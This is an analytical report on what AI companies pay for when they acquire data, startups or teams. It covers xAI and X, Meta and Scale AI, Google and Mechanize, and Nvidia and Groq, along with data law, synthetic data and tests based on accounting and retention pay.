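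A developer that is running out of text has more reason to pay for proprietary data, but it can also reuse the text it already has. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text.

The formula averages over all kinds of text, so it can miss the value of data on a subject missing from the model's earlier training data. A medical archive might barely change the average error and still make a model much better at reading scans. Similarly, training on last year's news four times can't supply the facts in this year's news.

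### xAI and X

Fresh text was part of the case for merging two of Elon Musk's companies. On 28 March 2025, his AI company xAI bought his social network X, formerly Twitter, for shares. The deal valued X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Musk said it would combine the companies' "data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

X's users write about events as they happen, which gives xAI's chatbot, Grok, current material to draw on. X also offers Grok to its users, more than 600 million by Musk's count, and their questions and reactions can become further training data.

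But xAI already had most of this. Grok had used posts from X since its launch in 2023, and Musk controlled both companies. In June 2025, X barred outside developers from using its posts to train AI models. This made the data more exclusive, but X could have done so without a merger.

It would be hard to justify the price by data alone. To be worth $33 billion, a data licence would have to bring in $8.7 billion a year for five years, about 145 times what Google reportedly paid Reddit. X also had an advertising business, and the merger gave its investors shares in a faster-growing company. Since Musk was on both sides of the deal, the $33 billion isn't good evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid for X or any part of it.

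### From stored text to expert work

Developers increasingly want data that nobody has written down yet, such as expert feedback, in which people write good answers or choose the better of two. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train GPT-3 this way. People preferred the answers of a small model trained on this feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A small amount of data aimed at a particular weakness can therefore be worth more than a huge archive.

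Proprietary training data is expensive because someone has to produce it. Semafor's *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* reported that Scale AI paid professors, programmers and comedians to turn their knowledge into training data, and that costs were rising as developers asked for more specialised work.

Records of product use are another source of proprietary data. A code editor like Cursor can record which suggestions programmers keep or delete, and competitors can't collect this from the public web. Meta tried to create similar records by collecting data on its employees' work. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that the programme drew accusations of surveillance, and IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that Meta paused it in June 2026.

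For both kinds, the flow of new data usually matters more than what the company has stored, so a buyer has more reason to want control of the company, or at least a long contract with it.

### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose contractors label data and write examples for AI developers. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its new AI laboratory. He took about ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

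Meta said it and Scale AI would deepen their work on data. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reported that the deal gave Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. Semafor described part of the investment as an advance payment for data collection. But a source told RTÉ that the deal's main purpose was to hire Wang.

Investors valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, which would make a 49% stake worth $6.8 billion. Meta paid $7.5 billion more than that for its 49% stake. If all of that premium was for five years of better access to data, the access would have to be worth $2 billion a year at a 10% discount rate. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay Scale only about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

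The 2024 valuation may have been out of date. Scale had reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $25 billion in a share sale earlier in 2025. At that valuation, Meta's extra payment would shrink to about $2 billion, or $540 million a year, which a large AI developer could conceivably spend on labelling.

Other evidence favours the view that Meta mostly wanted Wang. CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) reported that Meta's shares came with no votes, so Meta didn't gain control of Scale's data operations. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that a year later Meta was drafting its own engineers to label data. Buying half of Scale hadn't solved Meta's data problem, though Meta may have needed programmers' expertise that Scale couldn't supply.

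The deal also damaged what Meta had bought. A developer that hires a labelling company has to show it unreleased model outputs, its grading standards and sometimes its plans, as Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* explains. Within days of the news of Meta's stake, Google was planning to leave. xAI reportedly paused its work, and Microsoft was reported to be considering leaving. OpenAI was also winding down its contract, but heise online's *After Meta entry* says it had decided to do so months earlier.

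Verdict reports that Scale's 2024 revenue was $870 million, so investors had valued it at about 16 times revenue. At that multiple, losing the $200 million that Google planned to spend would reduce Scale's value by $3.2 billion. Meta would bear about $1.6 billion of that loss, while an ordinary customer with a large labelling contract would bear none of it.

Scale's sales recovered better than this suggests. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, and Scale AI's *Scale's Next Era* (2026) states that the data business did best in the second half of the year, after the deal, and had become profitable. Both accounts come from the company. Reported revenue grew by about 15% even though Scale cut 14% of its staff in July. At 16 times revenue, Scale would be worth about $16 billion, well above its 2024 valuation but far below the $29 billion implied by Meta's investment.

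Much of the growth came from building AI applications for companies and governments. By July 2026, Scale expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves leading AI laboratories. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, so some of the lost work may have continued or returned. But if Meta invested to secure a large supplier of training data, that supplier is now concentrating on building applications instead.

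### Google and Mechanize

Some of the newest training data comes as training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025, builds them for AI agents that write software. According to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an agent receives a realistic job, such as adding a feature or fixing a program it has never seen, and its developer then trains it to repeat what earned high grades. One of Mechanize's tests gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

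A training environment is as easy to copy as a book, but it becomes less useful as agents improve. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets the same grade every time, so it learns nothing about which approach is better. Developers then need harder tasks, so the people who can design them are worth more than the tasks they have already made.

In August 2026, Google was in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, put the deal's value at more than $1.5 billion, three times investors' April valuation of the company. The proposed licence was non-exclusive, and Mechanize would keep its technology. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) linked Google's interest to its own coding agents, which were generally considered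 worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Google completed the deal. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, along with more than ten engineers. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. The article says the financial terms are public but gives only the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, so the final price is uncertain.

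If the price was $1.5 billion, the deal would have to add about $400 million a year to Google's profit for five years to break even. That isn't absurd for a company trying to catch up in coding, since Anthropic's Claude Code alone had revenue of $2.5 billion a year by February. But Google probably paid very little of the price for existing environments. Competitors could license the same ones, and Hutchinson points out that such licences lose much of their value without the engineers behind them. IT之家 also reported that the new hires mostly work on mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning, so Google seems to have wanted their skill at improving models as well as designing tests.

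Google could also have bought environments from other suppliers. Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, bought the environment maker Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*), and Scale also plans to train models in more realistic environments. With several suppliers competing, a licence for finished environments should get cheaper, but the few people who can design tasks hard enough for the best agents can still ask for a lot of money.

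### Legal limits on acquired data

A buyer that acquires a company's data also takes on the promises the company made when collecting it. WhatsApp had told users that it would not use their information for advertising. In April 2014 the FTC warned Facebook and WhatsApp that breaking such promises after the purchase could be illegal, and that they would need users' clear consent to use existing data in a materially different way.

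European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and generally can't collect it for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Data that is legal to store may therefore be worth very little to an AI developer. In March 2018, WhatsApp promised the British data protection authority that it would not share users' personal data with Facebook until it could do so in line with the new rules. In August 2024, the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months that year.

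Authorities can also make a company delete what it built with the data. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos without proper consent. A buyer that trained an expensive model on data it had no right to use could lose far more than it paid for the data.

Copyright makes exclusive data harder to buy, because X's users own their posts and only give X permission to use them. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's first complaint against Bright Data, a company that copies public web pages, partly because X was trying to control material whose copyright belonged to its users. If anyone can collect the posts, owning the site gives a buyer little exclusivity. X can still make large-scale copying difficult with logins and other technical barriers.

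Two rulings from the same court in June 2025 affected the price of books and other published text. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books without permission but could not legally keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing it had argued their case badly, and he warned that such training would often be illegal if it flooded the market with competing works. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book.

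If training on legally acquired books needs no permission, a developer can pay a book's cover price instead of a licence fee. A settlement of $3,000 per pirated book is many times that price. Someone who buys a startup's shares also takes on its legal liabilities, so careful records of where its data came from are valuable to the buyer. If the startup had trained on 100,000 pirated books, a settlement at the same rate would cost $300 million, and a sensible buyer would lower the offer to account for that risk.

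### Ageing and synthetic data

Some data also loses value faster than other data. Suppose a news archive is worth $60 million to a developer in its first year and a third less each year after that. Over five years, at a 10% discount rate, it is worth $127 million, while a feed that stays up to date and is worth $60 million every year is worth $227 million. The developer should pay at most the $100 million difference for the updates. The difference would be much smaller for mathematics textbooks, which go out of date slowly.

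Developers can also generate data with AI, which limits what they will pay people to produce. This works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can attempt a million programming problems, and the developer can keep the solutions that pass the tests. Without a good check, errors can accumulate. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoids this.

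A developer that keeps its old text can therefore use synthetic data quite safely, and sellers of ordinary text and simple programming exercises will struggle to raise prices. Sellers of expert judgement are in a better position because no automatic test can tell whether a legal argument would persuade a judge or a treatment plan suits a particular patient. For now, developers have to pay lawyers and doctors to assess these.

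## What accounts and deal terms reveal about a buyer's aim

Buyers rarely say how much of a price was for people, customers or data. But listed companies must publish how they divided the price of a large purchase, and filings and press reports often reveal who received the money and on what terms. Although the largest number in the accounts is almost no help, these sources give a fair idea of what a buyer wanted.

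### Four purchases side by side

Facebook's *Form 10-K* for 2014 breaks down the prices the company paid for WhatsApp and for Oculus, a virtual-reality company it bought the same year. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) does the same for Groq. The Instagram figures come from a press report on Facebook's 2012 accounts and combine everything except goodwill into one total.

| $ millions | WhatsApp | Oculus | Instagram | Groq |
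|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired users | 2,026 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Trade names | 448 | 113 | – | 0 |
| Technology | 288 | 235 | – | 2,500 |
| Other assets, minus debts and deferred tax | −911 | −28 | – | 0 |
| All of the above | 1,851 | 320 | 86 | 2,500 |
| Goodwill | 15,342 | 1,533 | 435 | 14,400 |
| Recorded price | 17,193 | 1,853 | 521 | 16,900 |
| Goodwill as a share of the price | 89% | 83% | 83% | 85% |

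Facebook's figures for WhatsApp and Oculus were preliminary. The Instagram split is less certain because *Facebook instagram acquisition 715 million* (The Verge Today, 2012) describes the $435 million loosely, and that amount may include assets other than goodwill.

Goodwill makes up 83% to 89% of the recorded price in all four deals. WhatsApp had 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it, while Facebook recorded no users for Oculus and Nvidia took no customer contracts from Groq. A high share of goodwill doesn't by itself show that a buyer was after talent, since the share was highest for WhatsApp.

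The share is lower in some other purchases, at 77% for Wiz and 57% for several smaller companies that Facebook bought in 2014 for a combined $485 million. Acqui-hires are mostly small purchases, so a good measure of talent should not drop when deals get smaller.

Facebook recorded WhatsApp's users as an asset, even though they could leave at any time. It valued the 450 million users at $2 billion, or about $4.50 each, which was only 12% of the recorded price. Existing users likewise made up 13% of the value in the earlier photo app example. The asset, which Facebook assumed would last seven years, could include only people who already used WhatsApp. The value of future users went into goodwill, as did the value of any new way to make money from users.

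Facebook seems to have assigned even less value to Instagram's users. At the end of 2013, it had recorded the users acquired in all its purchases to date at only $30 million. If that figure includes Instagram's users, they made up at most 6% of Instagram's recorded price, or $1 for each of the 30 million people who used the app when Facebook announced the deal.

### Why a team disappears into goodwill

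When a company buys a business, the value of the staff is part of goodwill. If the assets it buys don't amount to a business, under American rules it records no goodwill. It divides the whole cost among the assets in proportion to their fair values and records the workforce as a separate asset.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired staff from the company without buying any shares, yet it accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business. Under its accounting policy, Nvidia first checks whether substantially all of the value lies in a single asset or a group of similar ones. If so, the deal is a purchase of assets. Groq's technology was only 15% of the recorded price, far too little to meet that test. Under American rules, assets that don't yet produce sales then count as a business only if they come with an organised workforce that can turn them into products. Groq's designs and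 the engineers who made them fit that description.

If Nvidia had licensed the designs and hired nobody, it would have recorded an asset. Its decision to record a business is therefore better evidence of people's importance to the deal than the size of the goodwill is.

The choice of accounting category also greatly affects how the same deal looks. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that about 90% of Groq's staff were joining Nvidia, and the blogger ossa-ma's *Nvidia Groq Update* puts that at about 550 people. If replacing them would have cost $500,000 each in recruiting and training, or $275 million in total, and Nvidia had recorded a purchase of assets, the technology would have made up 90% of the combined fair value. The accounts would then have shown $15.2 billion of technology and $1.7 billion of workforce, so the deal would have looked like a technology purchase.

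Nvidia based the $2.5 billion it recorded for technology on the cost of recreating it, whereas Facebook valued WhatsApp's users by the cash it expected them to bring in. Nvidia's figure therefore doesn't measure what the technology is worth to the company. A chip design that costs $2.5 billion to recreate could earn Nvidia much more by reaching customers two years sooner, and that extra value would be in the goodwill.

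The explanation of goodwill in a company's accounts is often more useful than the amount. Nvidia attributes Groq's goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. Facebook attributed WhatsApp's goodwill to future growth, possible new revenue, advantages in the mobile market and a wider range of messaging services, without mentioning the staff. These explanations distinguish a deal for a team from one for a network. But companies write them in general terms, and a buyer worried about antitrust law has good reason not to list the removal of a competitor.

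Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* refers to spending on "an intellectual property license" in the Groq deal. That is the deal's legal form, but the technology is the smaller part of what Nvidia recorded. Nvidia's accounts treat the deal as the purchase of a business. Justice Department investigators could cite that treatment, although the accounting definition of a business is not the legal test for a merger.

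The structure also affects tax. Nvidia can deduct the Groq goodwill from its taxable income, while Facebook could not deduct WhatsApp's. American companies generally spread such deductions over 15 years. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $14.4 billion would save Nvidia $3 billion over that period, worth about $1.5 billion today at a 10% discount rate. The saving could offset part of the tax Groq may owe on the licence fee.

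### From $17 billion to $20 billion

Press reports put the price of the Groq deal at $20 billion, about $3 billion more than Nvidia's accounts show. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. It recorded slightly less than $17 billion because money due later is worth less today. By late July 2026, it had paid $2.9 billion of the $4 billion (Nvidia, 2026).

The missing $3 billion is probably retention pay. Axios reported that Groq employees who moved to Nvidia received cash for the shares they had already earned and would get Nvidia stock over time for those they hadn't, with both payments valuing Groq at $20 billion. The stock for unearned shares counts as pay, so Nvidia would have left it out of the purchase price.

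This explanation is an inference, because Nvidia's note on the deal gives no figure for the stock. Nvidia granted its whole workforce shares worth $9.4 billion that year, so an award of $3 billion to Groq's staff is possible. But Groq may also have paid its shareholders partly from its own cash. In Axios' timetable, shareholders receive 85% of their money up front, but the accounts show that Nvidia paid Groq only about three quarters of the $17 billion at closing.

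### How much of the payment depended on staying

Retention pay is easier to interpret than goodwill because it goes only to staff. Facebook paid $521 million for Instagram and issued $194 million of shares that staff would receive over three years, as Computerworld reported from Facebook's accounts. So 27% of the $715 million total depended on staff staying.

For WhatsApp, the calculation has three steps:

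1. Facebook paid $4.6 billion in cash and $13.8 billion in shares. Of this, $879 million depended on staff continuing to work there for up to three years.
2. It also granted WhatsApp's employees 46 million share units. At the closing-day price of $77.56, these were worth $3.6 billion.
3. The total payment was therefore $21.9 billion, of which $4.4 billion, or 20%, depended on staying.

Few AI deals disclose enough for the same calculation. The table includes rough estimates from the reported terms of four of them.

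| Deal | Payment that depends on staying | Total payment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Wiz | Up to $2.5 billion | $32 billion | Up to 8% |
| Facebook and Oculus | $284 million | $2.2 billion | 13% |
| Nvidia and Groq | Perhaps $3 billion | $20 billion | 15% |
| Facebook and WhatsApp | $4.4 billion | $21.9 billion | 20% |
| Facebook and Instagram | $194 million | $715 million | 27% |
| Google and Windsurf | About $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 50% |
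| Amazon and Decart | Up to $4.8 billion | $7.5 billion | Up to 64% |

The Wiz figure is accurate only if retention pay explains the whole difference between the announced price and the price in Alphabet's accounts. The Oculus figure excludes a milestone bonus, which staff would also have had to stay to collect.

The highest and lowest shares in the table fit what else is known about the deals. Google bought Wiz as a business with paying customers, and only a small part of the price depended on staff. At Windsurf and Decart, half or more of the price did. A share in the middle, such as 15% or 25%, is weak evidence of what the buyer wanted. Facebook tied a larger share of the price to staff at Instagram and WhatsApp, where it was buying networks, than at Oculus, which had no large user base.

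One reason is that the proportion depends on who owned the startup. According to The Next Web, the unconditional shares in the Instagram deal went to outside investors, while the staff, including the founders, got shares they had to wait for. Much of the retention pay was therefore payment for the employees' own stake in Instagram, which Facebook paid out slowly.

Suppose two buyers each pay $100 million for equally good teams, and each makes half of the staff's payout depend on their staying. If the staff own 60% of the first startup and 20% of the second, 30% of the first price depends on staff staying, compared with only 10% of the second, even though both buyers are equally worried about losing their engineers.

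The terms for particular people can reveal more than the total price. Axios reported that about 50 of the Groq employees joining Nvidia would immediately receive cash for all their shares, including those they hadn't yet earned. They would lose none of that money by leaving Nvidia, though it may have given them new awards that depend on staying. Decart's founders must stay for five years to collect their full payment.

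Many deals can't go in the table because too little about them has been disclosed. What Microsoft promised the staff it hired from Inflection, for example, is not public. Smaller purchases may get only a brief mention in the buyer's accounts. Nvidia's annual report mentions that it bought a company in December 2025 and issued about $31 million of shares to one key employee.

### Why price per employee misleads

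Journalists covering talent deals often divide the price by the number of people the buyer gets. The result is an unreliable measure of what each engineer is worth, because it is also very high for deals that had little to do with hiring.

| Deal | Payment | People | Payment per person ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and WhatsApp | $21.9 billion | 55 | 400 |
| Facebook and Instagram, as announced | $1 billion | 13 | 77 |
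| Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | 40 | 60 |
| Facebook and Instagram, at closing | $715 million | 13 | 55 |
| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion | 109 | 55 |
| Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion | 550 | 31 |

Instagram cost as much per employee at closing as Nvidia agreed to pay per Poolside engineer, and more at the announced price. WhatsApp cost nearly seven times as much per employee as Windsurf. A messaging service can serve hundreds of millions of people with a few dozen engineers, so the price per employee is highest when employees are a small part of what the buyer is paying for.

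Counting only retention pay doesn't solve the problem. Retention pay comes to about $81 million for each WhatsApp employee and $30 million for each person who moved from Windsurf to Google. Facebook could afford to be generous because WhatsApp's 55 employees were running a service for which it had paid billions, and losing them might have damaged that service. Their pay therefore reflected the value of the network as well as their skills.

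The number of people who move is often uncertain too. The Groq count comes from a single blog, and if only 300 people had moved, the price per person would rise from $31 million to $57 million.

### Five better tests

The following questions are harder to reduce to a number, but they distinguish between deals much better.

1. What did the buyer take? A buyer that pays extra for a whole company probably wants more than its engineers. SpaceX could have paid $10 billion for Cursor's help, and it chose to pay $60 billion for Cursor. The test is weaker for small startups like Conductor, which a buyer can take whole and then mostly discard.
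2. What did it leave behind? Google left Windsurf's editor and customers, and Cognition then bought them, so they clearly had some value that Google was willing to give up. But a buyer may also leave a product behind to avoid a merger investigation.
3. Whose pay depends on staying? If only the founders have to stay, the buyer probably wants their leadership or fears that they will start a competitor. If a whole engineering team has to stay, the buyer probably needs its combined knowledge. Terms like these can also just protect a handover.
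4. Does the product survive? Conductor closed its cloud service within three weeks of the announcement, while Instagram is still running after 14 years. A product that disappears into the buyer's own software is a harder case, because the buyer may have wanted the technology and had no use for the brand.
5. Who else bid? The bidders' common features suggest what made the startup valuable. The companies interested in Decart all had large chip businesses or computing bills, which points to the efficiency software. Bids for different parts of the same company, as at Windsurf, are even more useful.

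The table applies these tests to eight deals. A question mark means the answer is unknown or depends on inference or unconfirmed reports.

| Deal | Taken | Left behind | Pay that depends on staying | Product since the deal | Other bidders | Most likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Whole company | Nothing | 27% | Still running | ? | Network, and removing a possible rival |
| WhatsApp | Whole company | Nothing | 20% | Still running | Google and Tencent were interested | Network, and keeping it from rivals |
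| Wiz | Whole company | Nothing | Up to 8% (?) | Still on sale under its own name | ? | Product and customers |
| Cursor | Whole company | Nothing | ? | Still on sale | ? | Product, customers and data, with the team (?) |
| Character.AI | Licence, Shazeer and several others | Company, chatbots and 20 million users | Unknown share; Shazeer had to join Google | The startup still runs it | ? | People |
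| Windsurf (Google's part) | Licence and about 40 people | Editor, customers and about 200 staff | About half (?) | Cognition sells it | OpenAI for the whole company | People |
| Groq | Licence and about 90% of staff (?) | Company, customer contracts and existing products | About 15% (?) | Nvidia uses the technology in a new product | ? | Team and technology; defensive value (?) |
| Decart | Core technology, founders and engineers | Video and virtual-world models | Up to 64% (?) | Too early to tell | Anthropic and Nvidia (?) | Efficiency software and the team behind it |

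Most of the answers for each deal suggest that the Wiz deal was for a product and the Windsurf deal was for people. Character.AI's retention terms are mostly unknown, but Google's aim is still fairly clear because it required Shazeer to return and left the users with the startup.

Nvidia's aim in the Groq deal is harder to identify. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) quoted a press report that the deal would give Nvidia "all of Groq's assets". According to Nvidia's accounts, however, it bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares. The second test alone would suggest that Nvidia wanted Groq's people, but it soon used Groq's designs in a product, so it must have valued those highly too. Nvidia probably wanted the designs and the people who could improve them, and cared much less about Groq's existing sales.

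It is still unknown how much SpaceX paid for Cursor's customers and how much for its data, and SpaceX's accounts may not show the split. If the accounts follow the usual pattern, they will show a modest figure for customer relationships and a very large one for goodwill.

All five tests are poor at detecting defensive value. Instagram looks like an ordinary purchase of a successful product on each, and only Facebook's internal emails show that Zuckerberg also wanted to remove a competitor. In the earlier example of three startups that each sold for $4.25 billion, the tests could distinguish the startup with the useful product from the one with the remarkable team. The startup that was a dangerous competitor could look like either, depending on whether its buyer kept the product or only the engineers.

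A startup's prospective customers, as well as its potential bidders, can help explain why a buyer wanted it. If other large customers had been considering Groq's chips, as OpenAI reportedly was, that would be much stronger evidence of a defensive motive than anything in the goodwill in Nvidia's accounts.
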